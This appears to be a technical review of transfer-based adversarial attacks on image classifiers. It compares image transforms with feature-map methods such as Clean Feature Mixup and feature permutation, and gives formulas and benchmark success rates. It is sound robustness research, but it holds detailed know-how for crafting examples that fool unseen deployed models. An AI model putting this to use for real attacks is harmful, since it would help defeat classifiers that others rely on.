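# Why image augmentations do not carry over directly to feature maps in transfer attacks

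## Transfer attacks, image transforms and feature maps

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit per pixel, so that an image classifier gets it wrong. The changed image usually looks the same as the original to a person. The attacker computes the change from the classifier's internals, which most owners of deployed systems keep private. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the adversarial example on a surrogate model, a network they can inspect, and then tries it on the target model, an unseen network that does the same job. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) explains that this often works because different networks learn similar boundaries between classes.

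Since 2018, researchers have found that transfer attacks improve when the attacker applies random image transforms, such as resizing, shifting, dimming or mixing, while computing the attack. A neural network also produces intermediate outputs, called feature maps, and an attacker who can inspect the surrogate model can alter those too. Researchers disagree about whether the transforms that help on images also help on feature maps.

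### How an iterative attack works

A classifier turns an image into one score per class. The loss, written J(x, y), measures how badly the scores for image x fit class y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. Developers train a network by adjusting its weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it.

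To know which way to adjust the pixel values, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Computing it takes one forward pass, which runs the image through the network, and one backward pass, which traces the loss back to the pixels. For each pixel value, the gradient contains the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose a little.

The attack keeps only the sign of each number. That looks wasteful, but it follows from the limit. If every pixel value may move by at most α, and the loss behaves roughly like a straight line over so short a distance, then the largest possible increase comes from moving every value by the full α in whichever direction raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method, the oldest attack of this family, takes one such step and stops. An iterative attack takes many smaller ones and recomputes the gradient each time. Most current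 attacks also add momentum, a running total of past gradients that steadies the direction. In the form that Dong and colleagues gave it in 2017, each step is:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

Here x₀ is the original image, g₀ is zero and μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step (usually μ = 1, which keeps all of it). Dividing the gradient by the sum of its absolute values keeps a step with an unusually large gradient from outweighing the others. If a pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, clipping sets it to the nearest limit of the permitted range.

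Most of the studies discussed here set ε to 16/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each may move up to 16 levels in either direction, about 6% of the full range. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which reviews and benchmarks more than a hundred attacks, uses this limit with steps of 1.6/255.

In the untargeted attack above, y is the correct class, and any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack must make the model predict one chosen wrong class. The attacker sets y to that class and subtracts the signed step instead of adding it, to lower the loss. Many targeted attacks also replace cross-entropy with the simpler objective of raising the chosen class's raw score (the "logit").

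Targeted attacks need far more computation than untargeted ones. The 2026 benchmark allows 300 steps for targeted attacks and 10 for untargeted. *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) also uses 300, with steps of 2/255. At that size, a pixel can reach its perturbation limit after eight steps in one direction, so most of the run goes into revising whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

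### Why an example overfits its surrogate

Taking more steps makes an attack stronger against the surrogate but, without further measures, weaker against other networks. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2018) showed this with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The one-step attack fooled Inception-v3 on 64.6% of images and a related network, Inception-v4, on 23.5%. The iterative attack fooled Inception-v3 on 99.9% but Inception-v4 on only 14.8%.

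The pattern still holds in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and the older network VGG-16 as the target, the one-step attack succeeds on 54.6% of images, the plain iterative attack on 36.5%, and the iterative attack with momentum on 57.9%.

This is usually called overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data closely but does badly on new data. An iterative attack follows the gradient of one network, and part of that gradient reflects peculiarities that no other network shares. With enough steps, the attack exploits those peculiarities.

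Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, compared generating an adversarial example to training a network. The adversarial example corresponds to the weights, the surrogate model to the training data and the target model to the test data. If the analogy holds, remedies for overfitting in training should also work for attacks. One of the oldest is data augmentation, in which developers train the network on randomly cropped, resized or rotated copies of each image so that it cannot rely on incidental details.

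Xie and colleagues had used the same idea a year earlier, and had a second reason to expect it to work. Researchers already knew that simple transforms such as resizing make many adversarial examples harmless, and some had proposed these transforms as a defence. An adversarial example that still works after random resizing cannot depend on the exact alignment of a few pixels, so it is more likely to fool a different network.

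However, the transform T must be what Lin and colleagues called "loss-preserving", meaning that the loss on T(x) stays close to the loss on x. Applying such a transform before the network then gives a new network that is about as good as the old one. The attacker can thus obtain many surrogates from one trained network, which Lin and colleagues called model augmentation. If T instead makes the network misclassify, the extra surrogates are bad classifiers, and there is little reason to expect their gradients to point towards anything that a good classifier would also respond to.

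### The standard image transforms

At each step, the Diverse Inputs attack of Xie and colleagues has a set probability (0.5 in their main experiments) of transforming the image. It enlarges the 299-pixel image to a random size below 330 pixels, then randomly pads it with zeros to 330 by 330. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. In their 2018 tests, this raised the success rate on Inception-v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%, and to 63.9% when combined with momentum.

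Zou, Pan and colleagues (2021) introduced the resized version of Diverse Inputs in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting*. They noticed that Diverse Inputs gives the network a larger image than it normally receives, which shifts its output, so the attacker has to keep the enlargement small. At every step, their method enlarges the image much more than Diverse Inputs does, pads it, and shrinks the result to the original size.

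Translation-invariant gradient smoothing aims to produce adversarial examples that still work when the image moves by a few pixels. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) began with a weighted set of shifted copies of the image. Shifts of up to 10 pixels each way would require 441 gradients per step, so they assumed that a small shift barely changes the gradient. Under that assumption, averaging the copies' gradients is the same as blurring a single gradient, so the attack doesn't need to shift the image.

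Lin and colleagues' attack averages the gradients from five scaled copies of the image, made by dividing its pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. This scaling dims the image without changing its size. To justify it, Lin and colleagues measured the loss of four networks on 1,000 images and found it steady for scale factors between 0.1 and 1.3. The darkest copy, at 1/16, falls just outside that range, so it seems that a transform can be useful without preserving the loss very exactly.

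*Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) takes a random image x′ from another class, adds a fifth of its pixel values to the image x, and dims the sum as in the previous method, giving γ(x + 0.2x′). It keeps the label of x. The proportions matter. Ordinary mixup, a training technique that treats the two images equally and also blends their labels, reduced success on the surrogate from 100% to 71.8% and hardly improved transfer.

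The original tests used different networks and settings, so the 2026 benchmark gives a better comparison of these methods. The table shows the percentage of images on which each untargeted attack succeeded. Every attack uses momentum and has ResNet-50 as the surrogate. ViT is a vision transformer, which is built quite differently from ResNet-50. The average covers 13 models, including the surrogate and five defended systems.

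| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 38.3 |
| Diverse Inputs | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 49.6 |
| Gradient smoothing | 57.9 | 38.9 | 15.3 | 38.8 |
| Scaled copies | 70.2 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 47.9 |
| Admix | 79.9 | 67.7 | 32.5 | 56.6 |

Gradient smoothing does not appear to help here, but it was designed for attacking defended models. Against one that uses an image generator to clean its inputs, it raises the attack success rate from 13.3% to 32.3%. All five rows are well behind the current best. The strongest transform-based method in the benchmark averages 91.2%, though it combines transforms with random perturbation.

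Targeted attacks remain much harder. With the same surrogate, three newer transforms that average 73% to 74% success in the untargeted test reach only 18% to 24% in the targeted one. The best transform-based method in the targeted test learns which transforms to combine and reaches 56.6%.

More variety can make transfer attacks less successful. Jiang and Chen (2026) found in *The Scissors Effect* that Diverse Inputs raised average success on four target models from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50. With an adversarially trained surrogate, one whose training included adversarial examples, the same transform lowered success from 76.0% to 65.7%.

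Jiang and Chen tentatively suggest that resizing skews the gradient's direction on every surrogate, and that the benefit of averaging outweighs this only where the gradient is noisy enough. Adversarially trained networks have little noise to remove. The reversal did not appear on a third dataset, of small images. Still, the result shows that a transform can do an attack more harm than good, even when the attacker applies it to the image, where transforms have worked best.

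### What a feature map contains

ResNet-50, the surrogate in much of this research, is a network of 50 layers, most of them convolutions. A convolution slides a small window of learned weights over a grid and computes a weighted sum at every position. Each set of weights detects one pattern, and because the weights are the same at every position, it can detect that pattern anywhere in the grid.

The output of such a layer is a feature map, which is a grid of positions, here called cells, with many numbers at each. A channel of the map holds one detector's responses at every cell, while a cell holds the responses of all the detectors at one position. An ordinary colour image has the same structure, with pixels as its cells and three channels for the amounts of red, green and blue.

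After two initial layers that shrink the image, ResNet-50 has four stages. Each stage after the first halves the grid's height and width and doubles the number of channels. *Towards Image Understanding from Deep Compression without Decoding* (2018) lists the first two sizes for a 224-pixel input, and *Biologically inspired deep residual networks for computer vision applications* (2022) gives the rule for the channels. The last convolution in each block multiplies the number of channels by four. The stride is the number of input pixels between the centres of two adjacent cells in the grid.

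| Location | Height × width × channels | Cells | Stride (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 50,176 | 1 | 1 |
| After stage 1 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 3,136 | 4 | 35 |
| After stage 2 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 784 | 8 | 99 |
| After stage 3 | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 196 | 16 | 291 |
| After stage 4 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 49 | 32 | 483 |

The receptive field in the last column is the area of the image that can affect a cell. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) describes how to calculate it. In ResNet-50, the first layer has a window of 7 pixels, and the pooling layer after it, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, widens the receptive field to 11. Each later 3 × 3 convolution adds twice the current stride. Stage 1 has three of them at a stride of 4, which adds 24 and gives 35.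 The next three stages have four, six and three, at strides of 8, 16 and 32, which brings the total to 483. This matches the figure in the paper's code library, *receptive field*. Versions of ResNet-50 that shrink the grid at a slightly different point give somewhat smaller values.

After stage 1, each cell depends on a patch about a sixth as wide as the image. Its 256 numbers typically record simple features such as edges, colour contrasts and fine textures. The whole map holds about 800,000 numbers, more than five times as many as the image. After stage 2, the patch is nearly half as wide as the image, and the numbers tend to record corners, curves and larger textures.

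A cell near the centre of the stage 3 map can already depend on every pixel in the image, and many of its 1,024 channels respond to parts of objects. After stage 4 this holds for all 49 cells, and the 2,048 channels respond to things close to whole objects or scenes. The network then averages each channel over the 49 cells, and a final layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 class scores. (These descriptions of what channels detect are generalisations. Individual channels are often hard to interpret.)

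The calculated receptive field also overstates how much of the image influences a cell. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li et al., 2017) found that the influence of pixels falls off from the centre of the field in a bell curve, and that the area with a real effect is only a fraction of the calculated one. Cells deep in the network therefore still correspond to a rough location in the image, even though nearly every pixel can affect them.

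Model augmentation also suggests transforming feature maps. An attacker can split the surrogate at some layer into an early part φ, which turns the image into a feature map, and a late part h, which turns the feature map into class scores. Applying a transform T to the image x gives h(φ(T(x))), while applying it to the feature map gives h(T(φ(x))). Either way, the attacker gets a slightly different network from the same weights, which is what model augmentation calls for.

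The second option, changing the feature map, also has practical advantages. It acts on object parts and textures, which are closer to the model's decision than pixels are. It can also take less computation. Averaging over scaled copies takes five forward and backward passes per step, and Admix in its original setting takes fifteen, whereas a random change to a feature map happens during a pass the attack already has to make. However, Byun and colleagues, whose 2023 method Clean Feature Mixup alters feature maps, warned against simply applying image transforms to them.

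## The view that image transforms disrupt feature maps too much

In one sentence of the 2023 paper that introduced Clean Feature Mixup, Byun and colleagues wrote that "naively" applying conventional image transforms to feature maps "may excessively impede the optimization" because of the "significant domain gap between images and features". The optimisation is the attack's step-by-step search for pixel changes that make the surrogate model predict the chosen class. If a transform garbles a feature map, the surrogate classifies badly, and its gradients are a poor guide to changing the pixels.

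They worded this cautiously, writing "may" and limiting the claim to naive use. They also pointed out that feature space is much broader than image space and that every network has its own architecture, so an attacker has to decide where to transform the features as well as how. ResNet-50 has dozens of feature maps, and a choice that suits one of its layers may have no counterpart in another network.

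The breadth of feature space and the variety of architectures make feature transforms hard to design, but only the domain gap implies that these transforms do harm. Byun and colleagues neither defined nor measured that gap. They instead left every cell of the feature map in place and changed the values by mixing in features from unattacked images.

### How Clean Feature Mixup works

The attacker attaches a small module to each selected layer of the surrogate model. Before the attack begins, they run a batch of unattacked images (20 in the main experiments) through the model once, and each module stores the feature maps its layer produces, called the clean features. This pass uses one of the 300 steps, leaving 299 for the attack.

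All fully connected layers get a module, including the final layer that produces the class scores. Convolutional layers get one only if their output's spatial size is at most 1/16 of the input's. Byun and colleagues note that this usually happens after two pooling layers. "Size" therefore seems to mean the number of cells, since halving the height and width twice leaves 1/16 of them.

They left out the earlier layers because large, low-level feature maps vary a lot with the random transform of the input, so mixing them could disturb the attack too much. The stored features come from the original image, but the network receives a randomly resized copy at each step. In the fine grid of an early layer, an edge in the copy often falls in a different cell from the same edge in the stored map, and mixing the two presumably blurs or doubles it. In the coarser grid of a later layer, both are more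 likely to fall in the same cell.

The modules store and mix the values before the activation function, which in these networks is usually a ReLU. A ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which discards some information.

During the attack, each module switches on with probability 0.1 at each forward pass, so a network with 50 modules would mix features in about five places, which vary from pass to pass. Byun and colleagues feared that mixing in every layer at once would disrupt the network too much. Using a probability instead of a fixed number of layers also lets the same setting work for shallow and deep networks.

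An active module shuffles the stored feature maps across the batch, so each image gets the clean features of a randomly chosen image, which is occasionally the image itself. The module then draws a separate mixing ratio for each channel, anywhere between 0 and 0.75 with equal probability, and computes a weighted average:

$$m_k = (1 - r_k)\,u_k + r_k\,v_k$$

Here uₖ is channel k of the image's current feature map, vₖ is the same channel of the stored map that the shuffle assigned to the image, and mₖ is the mixed result. The ratio rₖ is the same for every cell in the channel.

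As an example, take a channel with only four cells and suppose that the module draws a ratio of 0.25 for it:

| Cell | Current value | Clean value | Mixed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 |
| Bottom left | −2 | 2 | 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 2 = −1 |
| Bottom right | 6 | −2 | 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (−2) = 4 |

Each mixed value lies between the current value and the clean one. The next channel might draw 0.7 and end up mostly clean.

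The ratio also scales the gradient. The clean values are constants, so the attack can influence the mixed channel only through the current values. These now have three quarters of their original weight, so the gradient passing back through the channel shrinks to three quarters too. An attack that depends on a few channels therefore loses much of its effect whenever a module draws high ratios for them.

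### Why competing features might help

Byun and colleagues think of the clean features as competitors of the attack. They start from the idea that a network can recognise two images as the same class from quite different features. Early in the run, the optimisation may find a few features that work well on the surrogate and then keep strengthening only those. The attack fails if the target model is insensitive to them, so an adversarial example that draws on many features has a better chance.

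An image's own clean features pull the prediction back towards the true class. This undoes part of what the attack has achieved, so the attack has to find other features that also lead to the chosen class. Another image's clean features pull towards that image's class instead, much as a rival targeted attack would. (If the other image belongs to the same class as the first, they also pull towards the true class.)

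An attacker could compute real rival perturbations, but each would need extra backward passes. Clean features can replace them with little extra computation, because the network has already produced them.

### Results

Byun and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 1,000 images of 299 by 299 pixels, each with an assigned wrong class. Every attack ran for 300 steps with momentum and gradient smoothing. The table gives the average success rate on ten convolutional networks, including the surrogate. All the attacks except Object-based Diverse Input also resize the input at random, as in the method of Zou and colleagues. The times are for the ResNet-50 surrogate on one graphics card. The rows for Admix with dimmed copies and for the last combination come from *Appendix for Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023).

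| Attack | ResNet-50 surrogate (%) | Inception-v3 surrogate (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resized inputs only | 49.4 | 14.2 | 3.29 |
| Scaled copies | 62.8 | 16.8 | 16.16 |
| Variance tuning | 58.3 | 18.6 | 19.83 |
| Admix | 58.0 | 18.2 | 9.73 |
| Admix with five dimmed copies | 67.2 | 19.1 | 49.19 |
| Object-based Diverse Input | 69.2 | 29.1 | 9.05 |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 74.6 | 39.2 | 3.72 |
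| Clean Feature Mixup with scaled copies | 79.8 | 47.0 | 18.34 |

Variance tuning stabilizes the gradient by comparing it with gradients at random points near the current image. Object-based Diverse Input draws the image on the surface of a random 3D object and renders the result.

Every attack in the table fools its own surrogate at least 95% of the time, so including the surrogate in the average makes weak attacks look better than they are. Without it, the averages from ResNet-50 are 44.0% for resized inputs, 53.5% for Admix and 72.0% for Clean Feature Mixup. From Inception-v3, they are 4.9%, 9.2% and 32.9%. Mixing features makes the largest relative difference with Inception-v3, which is a poor surrogate for targeted attacks.

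The method also adds only about 13% to the computation time for resized inputs, while Admix roughly triples it. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (Liang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) later improved on these success rates by also optimising the feature disturbances, reaching averages of 77.4% and 42.4% on the same ten networks.

On some targets, the image transform Object-based Diverse Input was more successful than Clean Feature Mixup, though it takes more than twice as long. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Object-based Diverse Input succeeded on 5.1% of images against the vision transformer ViT, while Clean Feature Mixup succeeded on 4.3%. Against another transformer, PiT, the rates were 29.1% and 24.7%.

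Byun and colleagues also ran attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes, and raised the mixing probability to 0.25 for it. From ResNet-50, Clean Feature Mixup averaged 89.3% over nine target models, well ahead of variance tuning at 76.5%. From Inception-v3, the order was reversed:

| Attack on CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 surrogate | Average success (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
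| Resized inputs only | 26.9 | 1.88 |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 41.7 | 2.02 |
| Scaled copies | 42.4 | 8.54 |
| Admix with five dimmed copies | 45.9 | 30.94 |
| Variance tuning | 48.0 | 10.43 |
| Clean Feature Mixup with scaled copies | 54.6 | 8.84 |

Byun and colleagues did not explain this result. Clean Feature Mixup is still the fastest way to improve on resized inputs here, and with scaled copies added, it outperforms variance tuning in less time. But its lead over methods that work on the image depends on the surrogate and the data.

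### Which parts of the method matter

Byun and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate and picked ten target models that are harder to fool, so the averages are not comparable with those above.

| Variant | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Resized inputs only | 41.0 |
| Admix | 45.5 |
| Full Clean Feature Mixup | 61.9 |
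| One mixing ratio for all channels | 61.0 |
| No shuffling, so only the image's own clean features | 55.7 |
| Features of other images under attack, instead of clean ones | 59.2 |

(In the main text, Byun and colleagues put Admix at 37.0% in this comparison, but the results table in their appendix has 45.5%. Mixing only an image's own features beats it by more than ten points on either figure.)

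Most of the gain comes from mixing in features at all. The full method gains about 21 points over resized inputs, and using only an image's own clean features gains nearly 15. This fits the idea that pulling the prediction back towards the true class forces the attack to find new features.

Using clean features matters less than the method's name suggests. Features from images that are themselves under attack still raise success by about 18 points. Clean features add another 2.7 points, which Byun and colleagues take as a sign of their importance, but this is a small part of the total gain. Separate ratios for each channel add even less, and without shuffling they slightly lower success, from 56.3% to 55.7%.

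Attack success also hardly depends on how often the competing features are an image's own rather than another image's. An image gets its own features a fifth of the time in a batch of five and a thirtieth of the time in a batch of 30, yet Byun and colleagues found average success rates of 61.4% and 61.0% at these two sizes.

The amount of mixing matters more. The next table shows how success changed with the probability that a module switches on and the highest ratio that it can draw:

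| Probability | Highest ratio 0.5 | Highest ratio 0.75 | Highest ratio 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 57.2% | 60.4% |
| 0.10 | 58.0% | 61.9% | 60.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.5% | 58.9% | 50.3% |

Byun and colleagues concluded that the method is not very sensitive to these settings. That is fair for most of the table, but the success rate is about ten points below the best result when both settings are at their lowest or both are at their highest.

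The probability and the average ratio are largely interchangeable. Their product is the share of a layer's values that comes from clean features over the whole run. This share is 3.75% at the best setting, 1.25% at the top left of the table, and 7.5% at the bottom right. Success rises with the share up to about 4% and then falls, almost regardless of whether the attacker mixes often and weakly or rarely and strongly. Liang and colleagues found that success drops to nearly zero when the attacker mixes in clean features at every eligible layer on every pass.

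Too much disturbance in the feature maps can therefore weaken an attack. However, the disturbance in these tests came from Clean Feature Mixup, which Byun and colleagues proposed in place of image transforms. That method also disturbs feature maps too much when overused.

Mixing features also works best in combination with image transforms. The following averages are for the same ten harder targets:

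| Attack | ResNet-50 surrogate (%) | Adversarially trained surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum and gradient smoothing only | 0.6 | 8.2 |
| Resized inputs | 17.5 | 41.0 |
| Clean Feature Mixup without resized inputs | 9.3 | 47.1 |
| Clean Feature Mixup with resized inputs | 42.8 | 61.9 |
| The same, with scaled copies | 53.0 | 61.0 |
| The same, with Admix and five dimmed copies | 53.4 | 56.9 |

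When attacks are transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50, mixing features alone is less effective than resizing the image alone. Combining them achieves far more than the sum of their separate gains. This may be because, without resizing, the network receives almost the same image at every step, so the attack can still overfit to the exact position of each pixel.

With the adversarially trained surrogate, adding more image transforms to the pair lowers success. Jiang and Chen found a similar reversal for Diverse Inputs in 2026. How much disturbance an attack tolerates seems to depend on the surrogate, and changes to both the image and the features probably count towards that limit.

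### Whether the results support the warning

Byun and colleagues report no experiments, in the paper or its appendix, that resize, shift or dim feature maps. They gave the warning as a reason for designing Clean Feature Mixup, and then tested that design. Its success shows that it is a good way to alter feature maps, but an untested alternative might have worked too.

The comparison with Admix, which mixes images instead of features, comes closest to testing this view. The original Admix averages over five dimmed copies of each mixture. Byun and colleagues left these out of the main comparison to make the effect of mixing easier to see, and they used the same batch size for both methods. But the methods still differ in several other ways, any of which could contribute to the gap between 58.0% and 74.6%.

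One difference is that Admix mixes less strongly than Clean Feature Mixup. Admix adds only a fifth of the second image, because Wang and colleagues wanted to use information from other classes without weakening the attack on the surrogate. An active module in Clean Feature Mixup replaces an average of 37.5% of a channel's values, and at most 75%.

Admix may mix too weakly. According to *Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability* (2023), Admix's limit on the added image keeps the gradient accurate but makes the adversarial examples transfer less well. The paper's attack mixes the image with randomly shifted images from other classes, treats neither as the main one, and computes a separate gradient for each. But stronger mixing is not enough by itself, since ordinary mixup barely improved transfer in the original Admix tests.

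Admix also averages the gradient over three mixtures at each step, while Clean Feature Mixup uses one, which should favour Admix. When Byun and colleagues restored the five dimmed copies, for fifteen mixtures in all, Admix's average from ResNet-50 rose to 67.2%, still below Clean Feature Mixup's 74.6%. The number of copies therefore can't explain Clean Feature Mixup's lead.

The effect of where the mixing happens is harder to rule out. Admix mixes once, at the input. Clean Feature Mixup mixes in about a tenth of the eligible layers and picks new ones at every pass, so over 299 steps the attack uses a much greater variety of disturbed surrogates. Clean Feature Mixup's advantage could come from this variety and have little to do with any difference between images and features. A test could separate these explanations by mixing features at a single fixed layer, with the same proportions and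 number of copies as Admix, but Byun and colleagues did not report one.

The warning is about whether an operation that helps on images does harm when the attacker moves it to feature maps. Even a perfectly matched comparison would not test this, because it would only show whether mixing works better on images or on features. The results for Clean Feature Mixup count against a broad reading of the warning. Byun and colleagues took their weighted average from ordinary mixup, which is an image transform, and it raised success considerably when they applied it to feature maps.

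The warning is easier to defend as a claim about unrestricted use. Byun and colleagues designed Clean Feature Mixup to skip the early layers and to mix features only rarely, in both cases to avoid disturbing the features too much. Their results show that attack success falls when mixing happens too often, but they reported no run with mixing in the early layers, so their reason for skipping those layers remains an assumption. Resizing or shifting a feature map might also work under similar restrictions. It might also do more damage than mixing at the same strength, because it moves features to different cells, which mixing does not do.

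## The view that simple operations on feature maps work

Some attacks alter feature maps with operations that take only a few lines of code, and still transfer better than attacks that leave the feature maps unchanged. In *Diversifying the High-level Features for better Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier attacks often transform the image or refine the gradient but ignore the surrogate model. Resized, shifted or dimmed copies of an image all pass through the same detectors in the same order. Altering the feature maps changes what the later layers receive, so the surrogate behaves like a slightly different network at each step.

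In *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, Wu and Luo (2025) similarly argue for rearranging feature maps. Liang and colleagues also describe feature-level augmentation as an effective and efficient way to improve transfer.

### How altered features imitate other models

An adversarial example that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one. An attacker can compute it on several surrogate networks, but then has to obtain, store and run all of them. Ghost Networks (Li et al., 2020) uses random variations of one network instead. It applies dropout throughout the network, which sets random feature values to zero. In a ResNet, it can also multiply the skip connections, which carry a block's input past its convolutions, by random factors.

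These variations are useful only if they still classify well. To test this, Wang and colleagues masked random feature values in a ResNet-101. Masking 10% of the values in the last sixth of the layers hardly reduced its accuracy. With half of them masked, it still classified 60.0% of images correctly.

They attribute this to redundancy. A large network has more parameters than it needs, so training can produce many sets of weights that classify equally well but yield somewhat different features. If the attacker keeps varying those features, the attack cannot overfit to them and has to rely on what the networks have in common.

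Wang and colleagues also argue that later layers tolerate more change than early ones. According to research they cite on quantisation, which stores a network's weights at lower precision, the curvature of the loss decreases with depth, so a change of the same size raises the loss less in a later layer. That research concerns changes to weights, and although changes to feature values may well behave similarly, the mathematics does not show that they do.

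### The Feature Permutation Attack

Wu and Luo insert one extra step into a convolutional surrogate. It moves the values of some channels to other cells and then passes the map on to the next layer. The step has no weights and needs no arithmetic, and it comes in two versions:

| | Neighbour swaps | Random shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrangement | Each cell swaps values with one of its four neighbours | All cells in the channel change places at random |
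| Share of channels affected | 60% | 30% |
| Probability at each step | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average share of channels rearranged | 30% | 6% |
| Position in ResNet-50 | After the second convolutional block | After the fifth |

In Wu and Luo's formula, the affected channels are always the first 60% or 30% in the layer, so the others never change.

They are probably counting the network's sixteen residual blocks, each with three convolutions, rather than its stages. The neighbour swaps then happen in stage 1, on a grid of 56 by 56 cells, and the random shuffling in stage 2, on a grid of 28 by 28. If they were counting stages, the fifth block would be the last stage, after which ResNet-50 averages each channel over all its cells. Shuffling doesn't change an average, so it would have no effect on the scores or the gradient.

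As an example, take a channel with nine cells whose detector responds most strongly at the top left:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 7 & 2 \\ 6 & 5 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the top left cell swaps with the top middle, the top right with the middle right, the middle left with the centre, and the bottom left with the bottom middle. The bottom right cell has no partner, so it keeps its value. The first grid below shows the result. The second shows one possible result of random shuffling.

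$$\begin{pmatrix} 7 & 8 & 1 \\ 5 & 6 & 2 \\ 4 & 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 6 & 3 \\ 8 & 0 & 4 \\ 2 & 5 & 7 \end{pmatrix}$$

All three grids contain the same values, so their average is 4 in each case. But suppose a detector in the next layer detects patterns that are stronger on the left by subtracting the sum of the right column from the sum of the left. On the original it gives 17 − 3 = 14. After the neighbour swaps it gives 16 − 3 = 13, which is nearly the same. After the random shuffle it gives 11 − 14 = −3, so the pattern has disappeared.

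During the backward pass, each gradient returns to the cell that its value came from. In the shuffled grid, the 8 from the top left cell is in the middle left. The attack therefore adjusts the top left of the image according to how the next layer would process a strong response in the middle left.

Wu and Luo believe that shuffling the feature map makes the surrogate more like a transformer. A convolution combines only adjacent cells, so it takes many layers to combine information from distant parts of an image. A transformer divides the image into patches, and each layer can combine information from all of them. Networks built from fully connected layers, called MLPs, also mix information across the whole image. If shuffling moves a value from one corner of the map to another, the next convolution combines information from both corners.

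### Results for permutation

Wu and Luo tested untargeted attacks on 5,000 images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and fourteen target models. They set ε to 8/255, half the usual limit, and ran 50 steps. The table shows average success rates in per cent, calculated from the results for each target:

| Attack | 7 convolutional networks | 4 transformers | 3 MLPs | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 34.3 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 20.1 |
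| Momentum | 44.2 | 6.8 | 11.3 | 26.5 |
| Admix | 53.4 | 10.1 | 13.4 | 32.4 |
| Diverse Inputs | 55.4 | 11.0 | 15.3 | 34.1 |
| Random shuffling | 50.1 | 16.1 | 19.0 | 33.7 |
| Neighbour swaps | 60.4 | 25.5 | 30.8 | 44.1 |
| Momentum with neighbour swaps | 64.9 | 28.6 | 33.9 | 47.9 |
| Diverse Inputs with neighbour swaps | 67.6 | 31.6 | 36.3 | 50.6 |

(Several of the overall averages that Wu and Luo printed do not match their own results. They put random shuffling at 37.7%, ahead of every earlier attack they tested, but its fourteen success rates average 33.7%, slightly behind Diverse Inputs.)

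Neighbour swaps more than double the success of Diverse Inputs on transformers. They also add almost no running time. An attack on all 5,000 images took 4.3 minutes with neighbour swaps, compared with 4.2 for the plain iterative attack, 5.9 for Diverse Inputs, 15.3 for Admix and 21.6 for scaled copies.

In Wu and Luo's ablation, neighbour swaps worked well at every share of rearranged channels they tried, while random shuffling worked well only when it affected few channels. Raising the probability had a similar effect. Random shuffling also did better in later layers, and they suggest this is because the smaller grids there leave more of the overall structure intact. They conclude that random shuffling can destroy structure that the attack needs.

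This makes their explanation for the gains on transformers less convincing. Two adjacent cells in stage 1 are only four pixels apart, and each depends on a patch up to 27 pixels wide after the second residual block, so swapping them hardly creates a long-range connection. Random shuffling does create such connections, yet it succeeds less often on transformers than neighbour swaps. The comparison is imperfect because the main tests apply the two versions at different rates and depths. Still, a simpler explanation may be that neighbour swaps stop the attack from relying on the exact alignment of channels.

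Wu and Luo used only one surrogate and no targeted attacks. Their method is also missing from the 2026 benchmark, so its advantage still needs an independent check. The benchmark does include an attack that rearranges the patches inside a transformer surrogate before each attention layer. That attack averages 56.4%, sixth among the ten attacks designed for transformers.

### Diversifying high-level features

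Wang and colleagues' 2023 method transforms features and mixes them with clean ones, as its abstract describes. The transformation only replaces a random 10% of a layer's values with the mean of the features, and leaves the other values where they are.

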